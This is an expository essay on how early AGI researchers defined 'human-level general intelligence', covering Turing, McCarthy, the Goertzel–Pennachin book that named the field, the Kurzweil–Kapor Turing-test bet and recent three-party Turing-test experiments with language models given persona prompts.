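# What "human-level general intelligence" meant in the early AGI debates

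## The phrase and the five questions it leaves open

A long-standing goal of artificial intelligence (AI) is to build a machine with human-level general intelligence, meaning one that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, and about as well. In the 2000s a small group of researchers took up this goal under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). They contrasted it with "narrow AI", their term for systems limited to one task or domain, such as chess. They thought the rest of the field had lost sight of the goal, but they never agreed on what reaching it would mean.

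The goal of human-level general intelligence is older than the phrase. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". McCarthy et al. (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten people to work on the conjecture that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. McCarthy (2006), in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, wrote that the hoped-for breakthrough towards human-level AI did not come at the workshop. The funders gave half the money requested, and the participants mostly pursued their own research agendas.

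Later attempts also fell short. In the *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel cite the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. McCarthy argues in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, an essay that reached a journal in 2007, that the General Problem Solver's designers understood problem solving too narrowly, as turning one expression into another by permitted steps.

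In the 1970s and 1980s most AI researchers turned to particular problems and particular mental functions. Wang and Goertzel quote a standard textbook that praises the new rigour, with its theorems, experiments and real applications in place of toy examples. They grant the practical achievements, but reply that results in narrow domains have not produced progress on the original goal. Both views may be right, since they partly judge the work by different goals. McCarthy was harsher. He argued that slow progress and the demand for usable results had led many to "mistakenly redefine AI", leaving to people some of the work that a human-level program would have to do.

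The first calls to return to general intelligence came from inside the field. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) already saw a transition beginning from specialised "performance programs" to programs of general, humanlike competence. Wang (2007), in the online guide *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Wang still updates, dates the main revival to roughly 2004–2007. Established figures, including Marvin Minsky, one of the four organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, spoke of "human-level" intelligence. In *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (2004), Minsky, Singh and Sloman complained that most researchers had given up on common sense for techniques that each did one class of problem well and almost everything else poorly.

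Researchers outside the mainstream took the term "AGI" from a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited. About forty of them met at a workshop in 2006, and they had their own conference by 2008 and their own journal by 2009. Wang writes that to many of them, AGI was the original AI under a new name. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time.

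"Human-level" describes how capable a system is, and "general" describes the range of tasks it can handle. A healthy adult seems to meet both standards, which is perhaps why the two camps could treat their phrases as near-synonyms. That is harder to do in cases less like a healthy adult.

### Three chess players

The first of three examples is a program that plays chess better than anyone alive and does nothing else. The second is a five-year-old who cannot play chess but talks, builds with blocks and can tell when a parent is cross. The third is a machine, called the learner here, that has never encountered chess but could learn to play it decently in a week, and could learn many other skills at a similar pace.

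Whether a machine counts as human-level or general depends on the answers to five questions. Which human is the standard? Must the machine perform as well as people, or work as they do? Which tasks count? Must the machine have the ability now, or may it acquire the ability later? Must one system do everything, or may a collection of programs share the work?

### Which human?

If the standard is a grandmaster, only the chess program meets it, and only at chess. If the standard is an average adult, playing weakly is enough, and the learner reaches that level in a week. If any human counts, the five-year-old is the standard, and a human-level machine doesn't need to be able to play chess.

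Some researchers have argued for using a child as the standard. At the St Thomas meeting, Aaron Sloman favoured modelling a child of four or five as a more direct way to reach adult abilities. But McCarthy (2007) observed in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that programs may have some abilities that children develop only in their teens while still lacking some that two-year-olds have. Such a program could not be assigned a mental age. Children also differ from adults in which abilities are strong. The psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in Scientific American that young children learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly over the long term, so a machine could pass the child's standard in one respect and the adult's in another.

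The standard at the other end is to match the best experts in every field. A machine that met it would be called "human-level" even though it had a wider range of expertise than any individual human. Recent definitions still cover this whole range. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) cites a Google DeepMind scheme whose levels of AGI run from the performance of an unskilled human to a system that outperforms all humans.

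### As well as people, or in the way people do?

A *human-level* system is as capable as a person, by whatever means. A *human-like* system works or behaves as people do, whether or not it performs as well. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the two "logically independent", and chess shows why. People divide a position into parts and think about how the parts interact. The chess programs McCarthy described consider the position as a whole and make up for lacking this mechanism with thousands or even millions of times as much computation. They play well above human level but are not human-like. A program that copied a five-year-old's thinking would be human-like but would play chess badly.

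McCarthy saw two approaches to human-level AI: simulating the human intellect, and studying the problems the world presents to anyone trying to achieve goals. He took the second but expected both to succeed eventually, so he treated likeness to people as a possible method rather than part of the goal.

The Turing test doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Turing started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the best-known version, the judge has to tell the machine from a person. Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. The game is an operational definition, or close to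 one, because it fixes what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies.

A machine passes the test by behaving like a human, however it works inside, and that can differ from performing well. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and gets an answer after about thirty seconds that is wrong by a hundred. In another, the interrogator sets a simple chess ending and gets the mating move after fifteen seconds. A machine that added instantly and correctly, or played like the chess program, would reveal that it was a machine unless it held back.

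Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might think in a way "very different" from a person and so fail his test. He called the objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does pass. McCarthy concluded that the test is one-sided. Passing is good evidence of intelligence, but an intelligent machine may fail because it knows too little about people. The learner might well be such a machine.

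"Strong AI" also has two quite different meanings. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle defined it as the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" that literally understands, and that its program explains human understanding. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. To argue against strong AI, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he does not know, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's but still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so he concluded that the computer understands no Chinese either. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered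 that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, used the same words for a range of abilities. His Forbes article *Long Live AI* (2005) defines strong AI as machine intelligence "with the full range of human intelligence", and he expected hardware fast enough for it by 2020. The passage that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes describes its opposite, "narrow" AI, as equaling or exceeding human intelligence at specific tasks.

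A machine could meet Kurzweil's definition of strong AI and, if Searle is right, have no mind at all. Conversely, the program Searle was writing about was narrow AI by Kurzweil's definition, but people who held that it literally understood a story were claiming strong AI in Searle's sense. The program, by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. When Wang lists "strong AI" among the terms close to AGI, the natural reading is Kurzweil's. The two senses are not completely separate, though, since Wang and Goertzel included a chapter by Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti which argues that general intelligence requires consciousness.

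### Over which tasks?

On chess alone, the program ranks first and the child last. If the comparison also includes conversation, dressing a doll and guessing what a playmate wants, the order flips, because the chess program can do none of these things. As McCarthy put it, such programs "do not know that they are chess programs"; they mainly represent particular positions.

Wang distinguishes four readings of "general". A general system might solve all problems, a reading that critics attack but no AGI project has proposed. It might solve every problem that humans can solve, or every problem that a computer can in principle solve. Or it might be able to *try* any problem it can represent, with no guarantee of success. The five-year-old fails the first three and arguably meets the fourth. The second reading is the most popular, but it raises the problem with experts again, since no single person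 can solve every problem that humans collectively can.

The list of tasks has shifted with what was hard for machines. In 1970 Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease cars and get into fights. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it was clear that machines would keep struggling with physical objects. The definitions came to cover cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. According to the same article, the DeepMind levels proposal specifies neither the tasks nor how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.

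McCarthy described generality without relying on a list. In a "bounded informatic situation", such as chess, a person decides beforehand which facts matter, and the program reasons within those limits. In the "common sense informatic situation", nobody has set the limits. His example is an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants a calculation from air pressure, but a student might drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. Whoever marks the paper must judge answers that no one listed in advance. McCarthy held that a human-level machine has to cope with this kind of openness. The camps seem to agree on this, but it only describes the difficulty and doesn't provide a score.

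### Able now, or able to learn?

Neither the child nor the learner can play chess today, so if only present ability counts, they are equal and the program beats both. If the capacity to learn counts, the program no longer qualifies, the learner needs a week to learn the game, and the child needs perhaps some years.

Turing had a practical reason to want machines that could learn. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years and wasting none of their work, might write a program for the imitation game by hand, and he wanted a faster method. He suggested programming a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. He was unsure whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English, and he thought researchers should try both.

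The AGI group made potential part of its definition. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel explained, in a passage that Wang reproduces, that they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". There is a good argument for including potential. As Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out, nobody thinks an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject they have never encountered. A test score also mixes capacity with exposure, so a system that fails may have been unable to learn the material or may never have seen it.

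But potential is harder to observe than performance. "Proper experience" could mean a week of games or a thousand years of them, with or without a teacher, and almost any adaptable system will look general if it gets enough experience. An operational definition based on potential therefore has to specify how long the system can learn, what teaching it receives, and how well it must play at the end.

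### One system, or a collection?

Suppose an engineer puts the chess program in a box with a translation program, a route planner and ten thousand more, until the box covers everything on some agreed list. The box still couldn't do a task missing from the list, which the learner might be able to do after a week. McCarthy reported that a few people expected to reach human-level intelligence through roughly this approach, by writing many programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. He added that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary. Wang and Goertzel similarly say that most of their fellow AGI researchers believe bundling special-purpose systems will not produce a general one.

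This does not rule out specialised parts. Nilsson expected general programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as people do, and a five-year-old with a chess program on a tablet can already beat a grandmaster by copying out its moves. Whether the child then "plays chess" depends on whether the program counts as part of the system. Minsky and colleagues wanted a variety of methods inside the machine itself, because they thought no single one would ever prove best. In their view, a resourceful system needs many ways to represent knowledge, infer and learn, and some means of combining them. Wang has argued instead for a single core technique that researchers extend step by step, and concedes that the difficulty is making one technique versatile enough.

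## The 2007 book that named the field and set it against narrow AI

Ben Goertzel, who trained as a mathematician and ran the AI company Webmind in the late 1990s, began work around 2001 on a book about machines that could think as broadly as people do. He edited it with Cassio Pennachin. Its title, *Artificial General Intelligence*, became the name of the field, although the contributors shared no definition of intelligence and the editors did not ask them to agree on one.

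### Choosing the name

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase before Goertzel did, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Writing about arms races, he argued that self-replicating molecular factories, or a military production system run by AI without people, would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, because each side would fear falling behind once the other began to build.

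Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems could be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, and they did not need to be conscious or have any other ability that their work did not require.

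This definition is based on how well a machine can replace people in industrial and military jobs, not on how closely it resembles them. The comparison with the brain's complexity and speed fits this standard less well, since a machine could match the brain on both and still be unable to run a mine. Gubrud thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a computer does not tire, has direct access to databases, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling.

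The paper had little influence on the name. Goertzel wrote in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post of August 2011, that somebody pointed it out to him a few years after he had settled on the same words. His working title for the book had been "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial because, as he said in a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". He was doing some narrow AI work himself at the time, applying machine learning to genomics data and to the sentiments people expressed in online chat.

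Kurzweil's term "strong AI" already meant nearly the right thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to it. First, its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems, and an odd description of a strong chess player like IBM's Deep Blue. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but these are not antonyms. Second, "strong AI" already had Searle's meaning in philosophy. This objection holds even though Goertzel describes that meaning loosely, as the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one.

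Around 2002, Goertzel emailed friends asking them to suggest a name. According to his 2011 account, Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but found nothing better.

The other recollections do not quite match. In the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel says that the proposal came from either Legg or Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who contributed to the book, and that perhaps both think they invented the term. Voss told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg tried various ideas and chose the title together. He gave the same account in a 2017 article, which the blog post *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) summarises. Pei Wang, another former Webmind employee, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order.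 Goertzel says the group turned this down because Americans would have read "GAI" as "gay". All these accounts date from at least nine years after the emails, and Legg is the only person each credits with at least a possible part in the proposal.

The book's date varies by source. Goertzel's post gives 2005, Wang gives 2006, and the 2019 blog post gives February 2007, based on a bookseller's listing. The authors wrote most of the text in 2002 and 2003.

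The word "general" had two meanings from the start. Voss told Earley Information Science that it meant broad rather than narrow and also alluded to g, the psychologists' general factor. Goertzel, too, counts the link with g among the term's strengths, but he had reservations about the individual words. He thought that "artificial" suggests a tool, that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means, and that no real system will ever be totally "general".

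### Narrow AI and the autonomous alternative

In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors Pennachin and Goertzel classify the vast bulk of the field as narrow AI, with separate programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and proving theorems. They grant that some of these programs are extremely successful. They describe artificial general intelligence, by contrast, as an autonomous program that can handle many kinds of complex problem across different domains and has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

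Their engineering argument against working only on narrow AI is that the best way to build one aspect of a mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system, so many of the separate solutions will not fit together. They accept, up to a point, that solving the pieces separately brings the whole closer, which they write is a presupposition of much research on narrow problems. Their main example is their own project, Novamente, which combined ideas from several schools of AI, though most of those ideas had to be "reinvented" along the way.

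One unfinished project is weak support for so broad a claim, and the editors admit that none of the approaches in the book had been "terribly successful yet, in AGI terms", though several had proved useful in specialised domains. The two camps differed in their aims in 2003, but the general projects' working results were also narrow, so an outsider who looked only at what the programs could do would have had trouble telling the camps apart.

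The demand for autonomy goes well beyond breadth and is harder to interpret. Pennachin and Goertzel use it to judge other work, complaining that Soar, an older system for general problem solving, was not built to have real autonomy or self-understanding. Yet a few pages later they endorse definitions that leave out a system's internals, because intelligence is "about what, not how". The worries and feelings in the opening description look like internals. They could also be shorthand for visible dispositions, such as a tendency to return to an unsolved problem without a reminder, in which case the two passages agree. On the more literal reading, a machine that solved any problem its owner set but had no concerns of its own would not fit the opening description, though Gubrud would have counted it as generally intelligent.

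### Five requirements and a human yardstick

Pennachin and Goertzel then turn to psychology to say what a general system needs. They draw on Howard Gardner, who divides human intelligence into specialised kinds such as linguistic, musical and interpersonal, and on Robert Sternberg, who separates particular mental skills from the ability to learn by experience and the ability to operate within a context. They conclude that a system which roughly emulates human general intelligence should be able to:

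- solve general problems without restriction to a domain, "in the same sense that a human can";
- solve problems in some particular domains and contexts especially efficiently (they call this one only most probable);
- use its general and its specialised abilities together, in a unified way;
- learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
- become better at novel types of problem as it gains experience with them.

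A champion chess program fails almost all of these requirements, and so does the box of ten thousand separate programs, because nothing in it unites them or learns. The five-year-old who cannot play chess does well, as does the machine that could learn the game in a week, unless one insists on special efficiency. But the requirements set no minimum level of performance, so a slow or clumsy learner could satisfy all of them.

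Just before this list, the same authors write that human intelligence is "not all that general". Much of it is suited to situations that recurred in human evolution, such as those involving social life, vision and the control of movement. Most people estimate probabilities badly when the problem is abstract and much better when it concerns a familiar social situation. If human intelligence is not very general, it seems strange to define generality by what people can do.

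The two statements are compatible, because the requirement of domain-free problem solving concerns which problems a person can solve at all, while the requirement of special efficiency concerns how efficiently they solve them, which can vary between domains. Pennachin and Goertzel say that human intelligence is general "in principle", but that outside its specialities people have to resort to "cumbersome and slow methods such as mathematics and computer programming". They imagine someone with poor social intelligence and strong logic, who could eventually solve a difficult social problem by laborious reasoning, while a socially gifted person would see the answer at once.

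The claim is therefore one of degree, which is why "general" depends on "human-level" here. If no real system can be completely general, a definition has to specify how much generality is enough, somewhere above two domains and below all conceivable ones. Pennachin and Goertzel choose the human amount, which has the advantage that a working example exists. They apply this human standard only to breadth and leave open how well the machine must do in each domain.

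The phrase "in principle" makes this standard hard to use. Many people developed mathematics and programming over centuries, and a person without these tools, or without years to learn them, can solve far fewer problems. An ordinary computer is also general in principle, since it can run any program someone writes for it. Unlike the computer, a person can find, learn or adapt a method without someone else doing the work, but this takes time. A usable standard would have to state how much time the system gets and what education and tools it may start with, which the chapter does not do.

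The authors were uneasy about the human model and admitted that their requirements might be "a little too anthropomorphic". They allowed that a system might be so good at the purely general part of intelligence that it needed no specialities, but guessed that any system with resources as limited as a person's would have some. Goertzel later tried to separate breadth from level altogether, and in a 2011 post he mentioned a formal definition he had presented of "generality of intelligence", as distinct from its degree. By 2012 Wang and Goertzel were describing intelligence, without reference to humans, as a general-purpose capability that includes generalising to fundamentally new areas. In September 2026 Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "the human level is an arbitrary point". The same article illustrates the two dimensions with a pocket calculator, which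 is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but, in the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, already general.

A program could meet the standard of human breadth without being humanlike, so Pennachin and Goertzel call passing the Turing test a sufficient but not a necessary criterion for general intelligence. A program without a human body could hardly be expected to talk like a person about sex, ageing or the flu, and its failure would be little evidence of how intelligent it is. They add that people would fail the reverse test, since they cannot imitate even a pocket calculator without unreasonable delays.

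They argue less for the other half of the claim, that passing the Turing test is enough. They credit Turing with the point that behaviour defines intelligence, and note that some theorists, citing Searle's Chinese room, deny that passing is sufficient. Their opening description of general intelligence includes having worries of one's own, but a program could pass by talking convincingly about worries it did not have. If that program would still count as generally intelligent, having worries of one's own cannot be a requirement.

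### Complex goals in complex environments

The chapter's best-known definition of intelligence comes from engineering. Pennachin and Goertzel begin with a definition from a textbook on automata, under which a machine behaves intelligently if, after training, it takes the correct action on new data within the same context. They think this fits the AI programs of their day but falls short of general intelligence, because the context never changes. A robotics book by Winkless and Browning defines intelligence more broadly, as the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions. This explains why Pennachin and Goertzel think little of chess programs, which deal only with arrangements of a few kinds of piece. Because "appropriately" and "unpredictable" are vague, Goertzel had worked with a variant that defines intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments".

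The authors concede that this is still subjective, because someone has to judge which goals and environments are complex. They suggest that the human environment might look as predictable to a creature that could live in ten dimensions as chess looks to people. But even people can judge chess either way, since it is simple if they count the kinds of object in it and complex if they count the possible positions. The authors rely on the first count when they play down chess programs, but nothing in the formula justifies choosing it over the second.

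The formula also doesn't measure breadth, which was supposed to be the point of the new name. It refers to "goals" and "environments" in the plural, but it doesn't specify how many or require them to differ from one another. The chapter uses the formula to define "intelligence". The outline of a talk that Wang gave in Shanghai in June 2007 uses it word for word, in the entry for Novamente, to define "general intelligence". If adding "general" doesn't change the definition, the definition can't be used to distinguish a general system from a narrow one that is very good at something hard.

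It also has no way to trade goals off against one another. One would need weights for different goals and a rule for partial success to rank the five-year-old, who achieves many goals that are easy for people, against the chess program, which achieves one that is very hard for them.

To account for the resources a system uses, Pennachin and Goertzel propose a separate quantity, *efficient intelligence*, the ability to achieve intelligence using severely limited resources. They imagine an IQ test for computers, the CIQ. A program that scores 500 while running on 5,000 machines has more intelligence than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but less efficient intelligence. Dividing score by machines gives 0.1 for the large system and 100 for the small one, though they do not commit to this or any other rule. They introduce the idea in response to Wang, who includes limited knowledge and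 resources in his definition of intelligence. By Goertzel's formula, the most intelligent program in the book is AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter that assumes infinite computing power.

For some purposes the vagueness does no harm. The book points out that Hutter's mathematics applies to any definition of intelligence as the maximisation of some quantity by a system that interacts with a changing environment. Hutter can specify a program that maximises that quantity if time and memory are unlimited. The book concludes that, for anyone who accepts such a definition, creating AGI is basically a problem of using time and memory efficiently. The inference may be sound, but it is more useful to theorists than to someone who has two actual machines and wants to know which is more intelligent, because that person must first say what the quantity is. In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel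 still described ways of measuring partial progress towards human-level AGI as controversial.

### From a title to a field

The book gave scattered researchers a common label. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage similar work by others. The push to organise came from Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him in 2005 that AGI could solve the biology of life extension. Klein looked for investors, had little luck, and decided the subject needed a higher profile first.

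The two men organised the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. They paid for it themselves and charged no admission. The forty or so researchers who attended came mostly from Goertzel's fairly small circle. The speakers included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, Sam Adams of IBM and Nick Cassimatis of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) quotes a statement from Goertzel's institute that AI was ready to move from narrow problems to "human level intelligence" and "more broadly" to artificial general intelligence. On that wording, human-level intelligence is only part of the wider category of AGI.

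The papers came out as Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). In the preface, Goertzel writes that no one had yet created a program with "human-style or (even roughly) human-level general intelligence". He treats style and level as separate properties but defines neither, and he describes the book's topic as human-style general intelligence. Not every speaker wanted human-style intelligence. In the Shanghai outline, Wang quotes an explicit definition of "human-level" used for Polyscheme, the system Cassimatis was developing. Under this definition, a system is human-level if it can deal with the kinds of problem that people can and draw the kinds of conclusion that they draw, even if its mechanisms are unlike those of the brain.

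A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became annual. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* started in 2009. Goertzel called the conferences his baby and the journal Wang's. By 2013 the journal had published little, which Goertzel put down to Wang's decision to favour quality over quantity. It was also missing from a major citation index, and many academics got no credit from their universities for papers in journals the index didn't list.

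Goertzel believes these institutions mattered mainly because they made the subject more respectable. At the workshop he realised how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they kept quiet about because of "the reputation risk". The meetings let them talk openly, and he says the added legitimacy helped him and others, including some from IBM, publish a paper on AGI in *AI Magazine*, the field's mainstream periodical. This is the founder's own estimate of his success, and he admits that no one can know how the field would have developed without him. Interest had also begun to revive inside mainstream AI, so some of the change would probably have come anyway.

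He credits part of the growth to neutrality. He says earlier discussions of human-level AI tended to tie the goal to one particular method, whereas the AGI conferences were open to anyone who shared the goal. That was a sensible way to recruit from a small and divided population, but the participants did not share an exact goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger as an "illusion of consensus", in which a common term gives a false impression that people agree on their aims. This criticism is aimed at the recent, popular use of "AGI" and is less fair to the 2007 book, whose editors openly said that the contributors disagreed about intelligence and asked each to state the concept behind their work.

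Those early disagreements were still unsettled when executives began to announce that AGI had arrived. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said so, or nearly so, about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, but neither gave a definition or a test. The AGI Society, which now backs the conference and the journal, published a reply. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The society proposed no standard of its own and wrote that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

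## Conversation and paid work as tests of human-level performance

Two proposals from the 2000s included a procedure for scoring machines, which the AGI book lacked. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the two had to agree on rules for deciding the bet. In 2005 Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with a count of the paid jobs that machines can do. Both tests judge a machine only by its behaviour, but the Turing test measures whether it can pass for a person, while Nilsson's measures whether it can do useful work.

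### The rules of the 2002 bet

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) registered their $20,000 bet with the Long Now Foundation as *Bet 1*. Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029. If he is right, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which he co-founded, and if he is wrong it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

Turing had not said how long the interrogation should last or how sophisticated the judge should be. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out rules that fill most of these gaps. A trial involves one computer, three judges and three human rivals, whom the rules call foils. A three-member committee chooses the judges and the foils. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their stand-ins, hold two of the seats and agree on the third member. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.

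Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by instant message, for a total of eight hours per judge and twenty-four for the trial. All the candidates try to seem human and may invent a life story. Human participants must be unenhanced by the standards of 2001, so they may not have neural implants or consult a computer.

The computer must then meet two conditions. Each judge declares every candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must declare the computer human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

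The ranking is the harder requirement. A judge who picked one of the four at random as the machine would take the computer for human three times out of four. With three such judges, the computer would fool two or more of them in about 84% of trials. The ranking requires the computer to seem at least as human as two of the three foils. Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 2, which gives a median of 2, and the foils have medians of 4, 3 and 1. The computer has outranked only one person, so it fails, even if two judges took it for human. A session needs at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how to combine their results, so the committee would have to decide.

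Other versions of the test set different requirements. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the likely terms of the top Loebner Prize, worth $100,000, in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). A program would have to fool half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation, a quarter of the interview time in the bet, and also interpret sound and pictures, which the bet did not require.

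Under the bet's rules, a computer that the judges cannot reliably tell from a human has demonstrated "human-level intelligence". The rules also specify much of what the phrase usually leaves open. The human standard is roughly the middle one of three people a committee picked. The tasks are whatever a judge can raise in two hours of typing, and one computer has to handle them all.

### What each man expected

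Kurzweil's main argument, as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) summarises it, was that neuroscience research was accelerating and that researchers would reverse-engineer the human brain and so produce programs that think as people do.

Kapor argued that people learn first through their bodies, senses and emotions, and that most of this knowledge is tacit and never gets written down. Reading builds on it. A machine that had learned mainly from books would lack this knowledge, and the judges could discover that because they may raise any subject.

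Large language models, which have since come closest to passing, fit neither argument well. They owe little to detailed study of the brain, which counts against Kurzweil's reasoning even if he wins the bet. They also learned mostly from text, the method Kapor thought would fail.

### How far machines have come

In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil, who stood to gain if the claim met the bet's rules, found the program lacking and posted a transcript to show why. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he expected a long period of dubious claims.

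Better evidence came from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported an experiment in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then had to identify the person. In May 2026 they published a longer account with a further experiment, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

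Most earlier experiments with language models were two-party tests, in which an interrogator talked to one partner and said whether it was human. In one such study, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. The three-party test should be harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

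Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes to question the witnesses. The time limit goes back to Turing, who predicted that by the end of the twentieth century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The study covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

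Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, were each tested with two sets of instructions. The short version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave some background, such as recent news. The "persona" version also told it to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The baselines were GPT-4o with the short instructions and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine over the real person as the human.

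| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, short instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than the 50% they would get by guessing. Both persona systems passed in both groups. GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it played against.

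The persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%. With the short instructions, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Its knowledge and reasoning were the same in both conditions, so the score can hardly be a measure of them. People wrote the persona instructions, after trying five prompts on seven models, and so did part of the work of appearing human, although the bet does not forbid such instructions and one could count them as part of the system. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes.

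The interrogators' questions support the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about style, such as a typo. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something, because a person usually knows less than a language model. Slow and faulty addition was therefore the right tactic for Turing's imaginary machine.

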